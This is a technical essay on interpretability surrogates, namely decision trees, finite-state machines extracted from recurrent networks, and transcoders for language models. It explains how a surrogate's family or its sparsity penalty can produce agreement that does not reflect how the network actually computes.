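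These experiments cannot settle whether a particular network uses thresholds, because they train models on rotated data, whereas the test for surrogates leaves the network unchanged. They do show that the original columns of a table, such as age or weight, carry information that rotation hides. A network trained on such data may have learned something aligned with single features, but in many networks the training procedure does not favour this. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) explains why. If the first layer connects to every input and its starting weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, rotating all the training inputs rotates every weight update in the same way. The weighted sums in the first layer then do not change, so any thresholds on single features in such a network came from the data.

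A tree fitted to the data instead of to the network's outputs could also show thresholds that the network never learned. Grinsztajn and colleagues compared a random forest and a network, both with default settings, on the two most important features of the "electricity" dataset. The forest learned irregular patterns along the date that the network did not, and reached a test accuracy of 85 percent against the network's 80.

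### Beyond the training range

A fitting procedure places thresholds between values that occur in the data, so every tree's output is constant beyond the range of the data. The 16-leaf tree for x₁ + x₂ returns 1.5 at both (1, 1) and (3, 3), where the sums are 2 and 6.

Many networks behave differently from decision trees outside the training range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. Such a network is linear within each of finitely many regions, so its output eventually becomes linear along any straight path away from the origin. Xu and colleagues proved that in a two-layer network, the difference between the local slope and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance along the path. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and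 infinitely small training steps, but the pattern also held in experiments with various depths, widths and learning rates. When they fitted straight lines to the outputs of trained networks outside the training range, R² was always above 0.99.

They also proved that, with enough data, a network of this kind learns a linear target exactly, even far outside the training range, if the training data cover every direction from the origin. The square in the example covers every direction, so a network trained on x₁ + x₂ would extrapolate to 6. If the target is quadratic, the network's straight-line extrapolation is wrong. A surrogate should reproduce that error, but a tree makes a different one.

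Running the network on inputs further and further from the data shows whether it flattens out as the trees do. If its output keeps changing, the flatness comes from the trees. The shape of a single unit is a poor guide to the result. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a GELU network that diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, levels off on one side and grows on the other. Networks of tanh units do flatten out, because each unit approaches a constant, so the trees' built-in agreement on flatness happens to be correct for them.

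### Oblique splits and models in the leaves

Oblique trees test weighted sums of features instead of single ones. A single oblique split reproduces the diagonal network exactly. Axis-aligned trees are oblique trees with only one nonzero weight in each split, so trees in the oblique family can differ in whether their thresholds lie on single features. But oblique trees are harder to read. With 100 features, a tree of depth four has 15 splits and up to 1,500 weights. For images, *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) constrains the directions of the splits by smoothing them and removing unimportant parts.

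A tree can also have a small model in each leaf instead of a constant. For the network x₁ + x₂·x₃ from the previous section, suppose the tree cuts the range of x₃ into k equal intervals and fits a linear model in each. The R² is 1 − 1/(4k²), which is 0.75 with one leaf, 0.94 with two and 0.98 with four. The two-leaf tree gives x₂ a slope of −½ when x₃ is below 0 and +½ when it is above. The tree correctly captures that the effect of x₂ depends on x₃, but the sudden switch at 0 comes from the tree, since the network's slope for x₂ equals x₃ and changes gradually.

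*Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models* (Loibl, 2023) compared four algorithms that build such trees, allowing only models without interactions in the leaves. For smooth interactions, all four needed many regions to reach high fidelity, which made the trees hard to interpret. Three of the algorithms choose a feature with a statistical test before looking for a threshold. The fourth, SLIM, tries every possible split and keeps the best. Loibl explains that searches of this kind tend to choose features with many possible split points, even when other features have equally strong effects. Trees built by the same exhaustive search can therefore agree that a feature is important because the search favors features with many possible split points.

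A decision tree with oblique splits and linear leaves can represent any ReLU network exactly. Each unit in the network is on or off depending on a weighted sum, and once the on/off pattern is fixed, the network is linear. The tree can test the units one at a time and store the matching linear model in each leaf. For a network with only 12 units, the tree may have 4,096 leaves, too many for anyone to read.

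### Listing every good tree

Selection is less of a worry if an analyst can list every tree in the tolerance set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) does this for small trees on yes-or-no features. It scores a tree by its error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf, and keeps every tree whose score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest. With ten features and a depth of at most four, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees, too many to check one by one. The paper's algorithm, TreeFARMS, builds trees in stages and calculates the lowest score that any completion of a partial tree could reach. If that score is too high, it discards the partial tree and all its completions.

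On a small benchmark dataset, Monk2, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ good trees in 46 seconds. A method that samples trees from a Bayesian model found 488 distinct trees in the same time. In one comparison, a random forest produced 767 distinct trees, of which only 196 were in the set of good trees. Agreement among sampled trees can thus be based on a tiny and unrepresentative part of that set. On survey data about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, Xin and colleagues found that two features recording how often a person goes to bars were the most important in every good tree. Trees without those features were possible, and the list of good trees was complete, so neither the trees' form nor the search explains this agreement.

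A complete list of the trees doesn't show whether they agree because of the network or because of the penalty. Suppose the trees are fitted to the diagonal network's answers with λ = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and thresholds allowed anywhere. A tree with L leaves scores at least 1/(2L) + 0.01L, so the best tree has seven leaves and a score of 0.141. Every tree in the set has between six and nine leaves. All of them split on both features, which is correct and informative. Their similar size comes from the penalty, since the best tree has 14 leaves when λ is reduced to 0.0025.

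TreeFARMS also needs yes-or-no features, so someone has to choose the possible thresholds beforehand. If the only threshold for each feature is 0, every tree errs on at least 25 percent of the square. The best trees then have a single split, and the set contains one tree that uses only x₁ and another that uses only x₂, so the trees no longer agree that both features matter. Adding thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 for each feature restores the agreement, because trees that use both features can then reduce the error to 12.5 percent.

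## Finite-state machines extracted from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a string of letters, one symbol at a time. Each symbol changes the network's internal state, a list of numbers, according to a fixed rule. An output unit can then accept or reject the string.

The usual readable surrogate for such a network is a finite-state machine. It has a fixed number of states, a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a list of the states in which it accepts the string. Two states are enough to check whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s, because the machine can switch states at each 1 and stay where it is at each 0.

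To extract a machine, researchers run the network on many strings, record its internal state after every symbol and group similar states into clusters. Each cluster becomes one state of the machine. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses a typical version with 20 clusters as a baseline. A cluster accepts if the network accepted in a majority of the internal states it contains, and each symbol leads to the cluster that most of those internal states move to on that symbol.

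Every machine extracted this way has at most 20 states, whatever the network does. Different clusterings can produce different machines, but all of them will be finite because of the extraction method.

### Internal states that drift apart

Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that clustering uses the wrong definition of a state. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering groups internal states that are close together now, but these can behave quite differently later.

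His example is a network with three internal units that outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01, which most clusterings would treat as one state. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region in which the network operates. Using smaller clusters delays this spread but does not prevent it.

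A simpler system in the same paper shows why. It doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and outputs A, B or C depending on which third of the range the number is in. Two numbers that differ by 0.001 are about half the range apart after nine steps, and halving the initial difference delays this by only one step. A number in the lowest third can move to the lowest or the middle third, so a machine with one state per third has two possible next states from there and no way to choose between them. A majority vote would pick one and discard the evidence that the clusters are not proper states.

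### One motion and two languages

A natural response is to extract a more powerful kind of machine. Computer scientists rank languages, meaning sets of strings, by the memory a machine needs to recognise them, and Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States* (2001), set out the ranking:

- A regular language needs only a finite-state machine.
- A context-free language may also need a stack, an unlimited pile of symbols from which the machine can remove only the top one. An example is the set of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The machine adds a symbol to the pile for each a and removes one for each b.
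- A context-sensitive language may need a tape that the machine can read and rewrite anywhere, with a length proportional to that of the string. Equal runs of a's, b's and c's are an example, because checking the b's empties the pile before the c's arrive.

Kolen argued that the rank can depend on the observer. He imagined a dot on a wheel spinning at constant speed. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is to the right of a dividing line and l if it is to the left. Each turn gives a run of r's and a run of l's whose lengths differ by at most one. For example, a dot that moves 40 degrees between looks gives five of one letter and four of the other. When Kolen pooled the strings from many dots with different speeds, he got a context-free language, since the number of l's must match the number of r's to within one however long the runs are.

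If the observer divides the circle into three equal regions, r, c and l, the same dot produces three of each letter per turn. The pooled strings now form a context-sensitive language that is not context-free, although the dot's motion has not changed. Kolen concluded that "the researcher's bias" makes a continuous system equivalent to a finite-state machine.

The example is a weaker objection when the network is trained to accept or reject strings. The network's output unit determines which strings it accepts, so the rank of that language does not depend on an observer. The analyst chooses only how to divide the internal states, and can check that division against the output. The higher ranks in the example also come partly from pooling the dots. A single dot gives at most three different strings with two regions and seven with three, and a finite-state machine can recognise any finite list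 of strings.

### A network that counts

Suppose a network accepts n a's followed by n b's, for every n, and rejects everything else. A finite-state machine can match it on all strings of up to 2N symbols, but it needs more states as N grows.

Suppose the machine were in the same state after i a's as after j a's, where i < j ≤ N. Reading i b's next would take it to the same final state in both cases, so it would accept both strings or reject both. But the network accepts i a's followed by i b's, and rejects j a's followed by i b's. To match the network, the machine therefore needs a different state for each number of a's from 0 to N, which is at least N + 1 states.

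A machine that accepts these strings up to n = N and no others needs 2N + 2 states. It uses N + 1 to count the a's, N to record how many b's are still missing once the b's have begun, and one for strings that can no longer be accepted. This matches the figures Wiles and colleagues give, 22 states for n up to 10 and 100 for n up to 49.

For any maximum string length, some finite-state machine matches the network perfectly, even though none matches it on all strings. Perfect fidelity on a test set therefore cannot show that the network is finite-state, though a number of states that keeps growing with the maximum length can rule this out.

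An analyst can measure this growth without looking inside the network. The analyst uses every string of up to m symbols as both a beginning and an ending, runs the network on each beginning joined to each ending, and records the answers for each beginning in a row. If two beginnings have different rows, any machine that matches the network must be in different states after them, so it needs at least as many states as there are different rows. For the task of detecting an odd number of 1s, there are two different rows for every m from 1 up. For the counting network there are 2m + 1, which is 11 when m is 5 and 21 when m is 10. With two symbols, m = 10 takes about two million runs of the network.

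This test rests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) also uses to test sequence models. By this theorem, a language is regular exactly when the table of all possible beginnings and endings has finitely many different rows. The number of different rows is then the number of states in the smallest machine for the language.

A state count that levels off is weaker evidence than one that keeps growing. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols are enough to identify a machine with n states. Strings of up to 20 symbols therefore identify the network's language only if we assume that a machine with at most 11 states can recognise it. A network could behave like a two-state machine for the first 30 symbols and then start counting.

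Real networks can learn to count. Wiles and colleagues describe networks with two internal units that learned to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n no larger than 11 in training. Many of the networks also handled n = 12 and n = 13, and one handled n = 18. They could not have done this by using a separate state for each training string.

In one such network, each a reduces the internal state's distance from a fixed point to about 78 percent of what it was. Each b then pushes the state away from another fixed point at nearly the reciprocal rate, so the state crosses the output boundary after the right number of b's. After ten a's, only about 8 percent of the original distance remains. Unless the clusters are very small, all longer runs of a's will end in the same cluster, and the extracted machine will not distinguish their lengths.

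Any network on a digital computer has finitely many internal states, and a defender of finite machines can add that noise and rounding eventually make the network miscount too. But the number of states is enormous, and every other program on that computer also has finitely many. Reporting a machine with 20 states is a much stronger claim than saying that the network's states are finite.

### Comparing machines at two resolutions

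Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, look for the same growth inside the network. They divide its internal states into accepting and rejecting regions, then repeatedly split each region according to where its points go after a 0 and after a 1. The splitting stops if all points in each region move to the same next region after a given symbol, and they prove that the resulting machine then matches the network on every string. If the network's language is not regular, the splitting never stops.

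A computer has to replace the continuous internal states with a grid of points, and on a grid the splitting always stops. Blair and Pollack therefore compare the largest machine from a 200 by 200 grid with the largest from a 500 by 500 grid. Similar sizes suggest that the language is regular, and a large increase suggests that it is not.

The networks had two internal units and were trained on seven small sets of strings that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. For each set, Tomita had found a finite-state machine with at most five states. The table gives the number of states in the machine extracted from each network once it had learned its training strings, and the result of further training.

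| Training set | Tomita's machine | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 | Still not regular |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 | Still not regular |
| 4 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 on both grids |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 | |
| 6 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 on both grids |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 | Still not regular |

Five of the seven networks appeared non-regular when they first fitted their training strings, and three still did after 10,000 passes through the data. A small finite machine could explain each training set, but these networks had generalised differently. Earlier researchers had used coarse grids to find a machine that classified the training strings correctly. Such a machine can exist for a non-regular network too, so finding one doesn't show whether the network is regular.

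The change to a regular language can be sudden. Between two successive passes, the weights of the fourth network moved a total distance of only 0.004, and the largest machine on the finer grid shrank from 2,564 states to 4.

Blair and Pollack call their results strong empirical evidence, not a proof. One reason is that the fifth network's machine shrank on the finer grid, so the coarser grid had made it look more complicated than it was. The method also becomes impractical for larger networks, because each additional unit multiplies the number of grid points by 500. Counting different rows avoids this problem because it uses only the network's answers.

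### Networks that really are finite-state

Merrill and Tsilivis extracted machines from larger networks, with 100 internal units, trained on the seven Tomita languages, all of which are regular. Their method, state merging, does not fix the number of states in advance. It starts with a tree that has a separate state for each distinct prefix of the sampled strings. It merges two states if the network gives the same answer at both and its internal state vectors there have a cosine similarity above 0.99. A final step removes any redundant states without changing which strings the machine accepts.

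With 300 sampled strings, the method recovered the correct machine for the first six languages in all five runs and for the seventh in three. For the seventh, it agreed with the network on 99.6 percent of test strings on average. The clustering baseline also recovered the first six, but agreed with the network on only 57 percent of strings for the seventh. As Merrill and Tsilivis added strings, the number of states in the final machine levelled off for the first six languages. This levelling off matters more than the accuracy, because it should happen with a finite-state network but not with one that counts.

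The merging threshold still matters. Lowering the required similarity to 0.5 for the second language made the method return a machine that accepted only the empty string.

Merrill and Tsilivis's networks behaved differently from Blair and Pollack's on nearly the same languages. Blair and Pollack trained on Tomita's few strings and suggested that comprehensive training sets might steer networks away from non-regular solutions. Merrill and Tsilivis trained on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols for each language. The difference in behavior is consistent with Blair and Pollack's suggestion, but the networks also differed in size and design.

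Every target language was regular, so the experiment could show that extraction works on finite-state networks, but not how well it works on other networks. Merrill and Tsilivis warn that for more complex recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, which can count, the extracted machine may only approximate the network's behaviour. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) begins its evaluation with the same benchmark, using networks trained on the Tomita languages.

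van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, avoided clustering and counted two strings as the same state only if they produced the same internal activations. Their network learned to tell whether the number of 1s was odd from strings of up to ten symbols. At first the extracted machine grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each training string. Once the network fitted the training data, states began to merge until the machine was finite, and the network then gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. After the removal of redundant states, the machine had two.

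With too little training data or larger starting weights, the states did not merge enough, and the network did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols. The procedure can therefore return either a growing tree or a finite machine, so the finite result is informative. When van Rossem and Saxe tried the same analysis on a transformer, they found no clear merging in its hidden layer but some in its attention pattern.

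### Richer machines for transformers

The more powerful machines that recent methods extract also have built-in agreements. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) examines a method that extracts grammars for strings with matching brackets. During extraction, the method treats every string with unmatched brackets as rejected without running the network, so every grammar it returns rejects these strings even if the network accepts them.

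When applied to a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets, the method returned exactly the two-rule grammar for balanced brackets. The transformer was then run on the strings that the method had skipped, and it accepted in 9,535 of 12,001 queries. A single acceptance is enough to show that no grammar in the family matches the network. The 79 percent does not estimate how often the transformer makes this mistake, because the learning algorithm's search determined which strings were tested. On 15 targets that did belong to the family, 24,228 such queries produced no acceptances.

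Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, approximate a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine that multiplies and adds numbers attached to its transitions. As in the row test, they fill a table with the network's outputs for beginnings joined to endings. The automaton needs as many states as the table's rank, which is the largest number of rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others. But the user chooses both the maximum string length and the number of states beforehand, so the automaton's size is not evidence about the transformer. To get such evidence, the user would have to increase the length and check whether the rank levels off.

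### When the machine is the product

Kolen himself gave the main reply to his criticism. If an engineer trains a network only to find a finite-state machine, and then discards the network, it does not matter whether the network was really finite-state. The machine has to do the task well, and the engineer can test that directly.

*Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) uses finite-state machines to route prompts. It learns one machine for each of four categories of prompt, including arithmetic. Each machine takes less than 0.05 milliseconds to run and needs no call to a language model.

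The reply does not apply to verification, which is the purpose of the work by Agarwal and colleagues. If an engineer proves that an extracted machine never accepts a forbidden string and then deploys the network, the proof does not cover the strings on which the two differ. In the bracket experiment, the extracted grammar would have passed a check that it never accepts unmatched brackets, but the transformer would have failed.

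## Sparse surrogates and the agreement that few parts are at work

People often make a surrogate easier to read by making it sparse, which means limiting how many parts it can use at once. Three inputs are easier to take in than three hundred, and a few dozen components are easier than the thousands of units in one layer of a language model. Because of this limit, any collection of sparse surrogates will show few parts at work, even when the network uses many.

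### One input or two

Suppose a network computes f = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is r. An analyst fits linear surrogates that may use only one input. The best weight for x₁ is its covariance with f, which is 1 + r. The surrogate (1 + r)·x₁ therefore explains a variance of (1 + r)² out of a total of 2 + 2r:

R² = (1 + r)² / (2 + 2r) = (1 + r)/2

At r = 0.9 this is 0.95, and by symmetry 1.9·x₂ does equally well. With an absolute threshold of 0.9, the tolerance set contains surrogates that use only x₁ and surrogates that use only x₂, with weights between 1.46 and 2.34 in both cases. They disagree about which input matters, so under the consensus rule the analyst correctly names neither. But they all agree that one input is enough, and that the output rises by at least 1.46 per unit of that input. The network actually uses both inputs and has a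 slope of 1 in each.

A one-input surrogate can fit well even when the network uses many inputs, if those inputs are strongly correlated. If the network sums n inputs, each with variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of r, the best one-input surrogate has an R² of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With r = 0.9, that is 0.91 for ten inputs, and it never falls below 0.9 however many inputs there are.

The agreement is built in here because the family has no surrogate with two inputs. An analyst could instead allow two-input surrogates and add a penalty λ to 1 − R² for each input used. The one-input surrogates then score 0.05 + λ and the exact surrogate x₁ + x₂ scores 2λ, so a one-input surrogate has the lowest score for any λ between 0.05 and 0.95. The family now includes the true mechanism, but the penalty prevents it from being selected, so this is agreement by selection.

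The analyst can expose the error by shuffling the values of x₂ among the data points, which makes the two inputs independent without changing either one's distribution, and then running the network on the shuffled data. The variance of f is now 2, and the surrogate 1.9·x₁ has a mean squared error of 0.9² + 1 = 1.81, so its R² drops from 0.95 to about 0.10. Refitting the weight raises R² only to 0.5. Two runs of the network are also enough to expose the error. The output is 2 at x₁ = x₂ = 1 and falls to 1 when x₂ is set to 0, but a surrogate that uses only x₁ predicts no change.

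In a sense the surrogates were right about the original data, where x₁ is enough to predict the output well. The mistake is to treat this fact about prediction as a fact about how the network works. This mistake is much harder to notice with larger sparse surrogates.

### Transcoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to that list. Part of the addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and part from a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP. A transcoder is a sparse surrogate for one MLP. In the version that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained, it computes

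z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)
output = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and z usually has far more entries than x. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly x activates it, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder adds to its output in proportion to the activation. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token. Sparse autoencoders have the same form but reproduce their own input, so they describe what a network represents at one point, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce a computation.

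Sparse surrogates are attractive because they make circuits, the chains of parts that produce a behaviour, easy to trace. A feature's direct contribution to a feature in a later layer is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activation depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so Dunefsky and colleagues treat the dot product as information about the model's general behaviour.

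That is only justified if the transcoder computes its output the same way as the MLP. The usual measures of sparsity, fidelity and readability do not test this, because a transcoder could do well on all of them with a different mechanism. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on these measures. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, they could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the autoencoder.

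The small number of active features is also weak evidence about the MLP. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) reports averages of 88 active features per token for the largest surrogate of an 18-layer model and 235 for that of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. A stronger sparsity penalty would have lowered both numbers and worsened the fit. As in the one-input example, whoever trains the surrogate largely decides how many parts it shows.

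### The absolute-value network

The clearest small example of a sparse surrogate with the wrong mechanism comes from Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. He presents it as an informal note to read with low confidence, but anyone can check the mechanism by hand. The network to imitate takes the absolute value of each of its inputs, which two ReLU units per input do exactly:

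yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each input is usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. On such data, transcoders easily find the right solution, which has one feature for each ReLU unit.

Olah then repeated one data point. The point p has a 1 in its first three inputs and 0 everywhere else, and it made up a fixed share of the training data, for example 5 percent. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that responds to p as a whole and outputs p as a whole:

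p · ReLU(λ·(p·x) − b)

The directions of the three ordinary features for those inputs shifted slightly, so they no longer responded to p. The network processes p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something the network had not.

The penalty explains why, because the correct mechanism needs three active features on p, while the extra feature handles p alone. If the penalty counts active features, it falls from 3 to 1 on p. If it adds up the lengths of the vectors the features write, it falls from 3 to √3, or about 1.7. The transcoder gets this reduction only when p occurs, so the total reduction should depend on the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the penalty. Olah varied both and found that their product controls whether such features form.

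This is agreement by selection. The correct mechanism is in the family and fits perfectly, but with enough repetition and a strong enough penalty it no longer has the lowest loss. Refitting the transcoder on the same data with the same penalty would be a weak check, since the same reduction in loss is available every time.

### Matching the slopes

The two mechanisms give the same output on p, but they respond differently to small changes. Take λ = 1 and b = 2, so that the extra feature adds x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 to each of the first three outputs when that quantity is positive. At p it adds 1, which matches the network's output. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the network's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1, while the extra feature alone gives 0.9 for all three.

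The Jacobian is a table of these responses, with one entry for each output-input pair showing how fast the output changes with the input. For the first three inputs at p, the network's Jacobian has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, while the extra feature's has 1 everywhere. Olah's proposed repair, Jacobian matching, adds the sum of squared differences between the two tables to the training loss. In this example the sum is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal. Other values of λ give a smaller sum, but no single feature can make it less than 2, because a single feature changes its output along only one direction.

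Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would take an enormous amount of work. Olah therefore multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v, which takes little computation, and penalises the squared difference between the two products. If the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, this penalty averages to the same sum.

In the toy model the added term removed the memorising feature, though the ordinary features for the first three inputs stayed a little off their correct directions. Olah points out a way to cheat, in which features have large weights and very negative biases (the constants added before the ReLU), so that they contribute steep slopes while being barely active. He also argues against aiming for a perfect match. If the network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, the Jacobian contains one large component for the active concept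 and nine small ones that come only from the sharing, which a good surrogate should ignore.

Measurements suggest that the problem also occurs in real models, not just toy ones. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared Jacobians on the 18-layer model and found that transcoders seemed to match the MLP less well as they grew. They note that sparsity limits the match, because a transcoder's Jacobian cannot have a higher rank than the number of active features. Their alternative surrogate avoids this limit because each active part applies a whole linear transformation instead of writing one fixed vector. It matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did at the same sparsity.

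*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that in the open model Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of a transcoder and its MLP had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the MLP's own neurons, limited to the same number of active units, scored higher in late layers. If Olah is right that even a good surrogate should score below 1, it is unclear how bad 0.3 is. Transcoders do not always fail. For example, in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a test on networks with known parts, they recovered those parts better than sparse autoencoders did.

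### Features that write to many layers

A transcoder for a single MLP must at least follow the network layer by layer. Ameisen and colleagues relaxed this with the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP and for every later one. The surrogate's prediction for the MLP at layer ℓ is then a sum over all features at layer ℓ or before:

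ŷ(ℓ) = sum over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′)

where a(ℓ′) holds the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ′. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for each active feature.

Networks often strengthen the same concept over several layers, which per-layer transcoders show as a long chain of nearly identical features. Cross-layer transcoders are designed to shorten these chains. On a prompt that asks the model to complete "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", written in a compact notation, the per-layer circuit contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features only, which the cross-layer circuit replaced with features in layer 1. For a capital-city analogy of this kind, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer circuit and 3.7 in the per-layer one. Cross-layer transcoders also did better on every measure of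 quality that Ameisen and colleagues compared, including reconstruction error.

But the Copenhagen prompt also showed that the merging can hide interactions between features. In the per-layer circuit, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer circuit shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the network really works that way, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents it.

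### Two steps rewritten as one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that the training objective systematically causes such omissions. Its main evidence is a hand-built two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1, and each layer adds its results to the residual stream.

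- The first layer computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1). One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ.
- The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer served as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four handled cases in which a pair did not differ. Anyone reading the circuit from this surrogate would conclude that the network computes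 its answer directly from the inputs, but the network's weights show that it computes e, f, g and h first.

An intervention distinguishes the two accounts. With a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the network computes e = g = 1 and i = 1. Setting e and g to 0 before the second layer uses them changes i to 0, whereas the circuit read from the surrogate predicts that i stays at 1.

The objective favours the shortcut because it charges very little for writing to extra layers. The penalty in Ameisen and colleagues' formula is

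λ · tanh(c · length of the feature's decoder vectors, joined end to end · activation)

for each feature. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. Joined end to end, these vectors have a length of √9 = 3, while nine separate features with vectors of length 1 have a total length of 9. The tanh widens the gap, since it caps the cost of any one feature at λ however much it writes.

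Every set of per-layer transcoders is a cross-layer transcoder whose vectors for later layers are all zero, so cross-layer transcoders can represent the two-step circuit. The researchers trained per-layer transcoders on the same network, and these learned the two steps, with second-layer features that read only e, f, g and h. The cross-layer shortcut is therefore another case of agreement by selection.

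### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the true circuits in real language models, so the paper can only test its argument's predictions. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the top prediction came from features in the first two layers, while the per-layer transcoders' contribution grew steadily with depth.

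This is weak evidence for shortcuts, because a cross-layer transcoder that works as intended should also lean towards early layers. If the network computes something once and then strengthens it over ten layers, a faithful surrogate would show one early feature instead of ten. A preliminary result by Shabalin and Piotrowski is also weak evidence. In two open cross-layer transcoders, they found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less its encoder vector resembles that of any single neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They take this as a hint that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but a feature for a concept that several layers compute together need not resemble a single neuron either.

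A case study in the paper comes closer to a real test. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer circuit contained features that promote forms of "sell" and others that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 newly written prompts with verb lists and on none of 20 controls. Pushing them in the negative direction made the model predict "selling", and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers had invented. The cross-layer circuit had no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its main paths ran straight from the earliest layers to the answer, as if the model had only memorised the text.

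Someone who used only the cross-layer version would conclude that the model recites the licence, while someone who used only the per-layer version would conclude that it also applies a general rule about verbs. The steering experiment favours the second conclusion, because the model itself responds to the verb features in text it has never seen. But the experiment does not show that the model relies on those features when it recites the real licence, and the paper concedes that the per-layer transcoders could be adding an intermediate step that the model does not take.

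### Objections to the argument

In the online discussion of the paper, one reader asked for inputs on which the cross-layer surrogate gives a clearly different answer from the network, because he cares about a wrong circuit only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. None of the 16 training inputs can show this, but inputs with values other than 1 and −1 might. Four units such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), one for each true combination, give the right final answer in a single step on all 16 inputs. But at a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, all four units are 0, while the network computes e = 2 and then i = 1. A one-step version of this circuit can therefore fail on new inputs, although the trained transcoder has different weights and might fail elsewhere.

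Lange, one of the paper's authors, welcomed the suggestion but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions. Two models could multiply any numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no test of their answers would distinguish them. The reader replied that he would not argue about definitions. Whether Lange or the reader is right depends on what the circuit is for. A circuit that gets the same answers by a different method is good enough for predicting outputs, but a person who wants to monitor or change an intermediate step needs the network to have that step.

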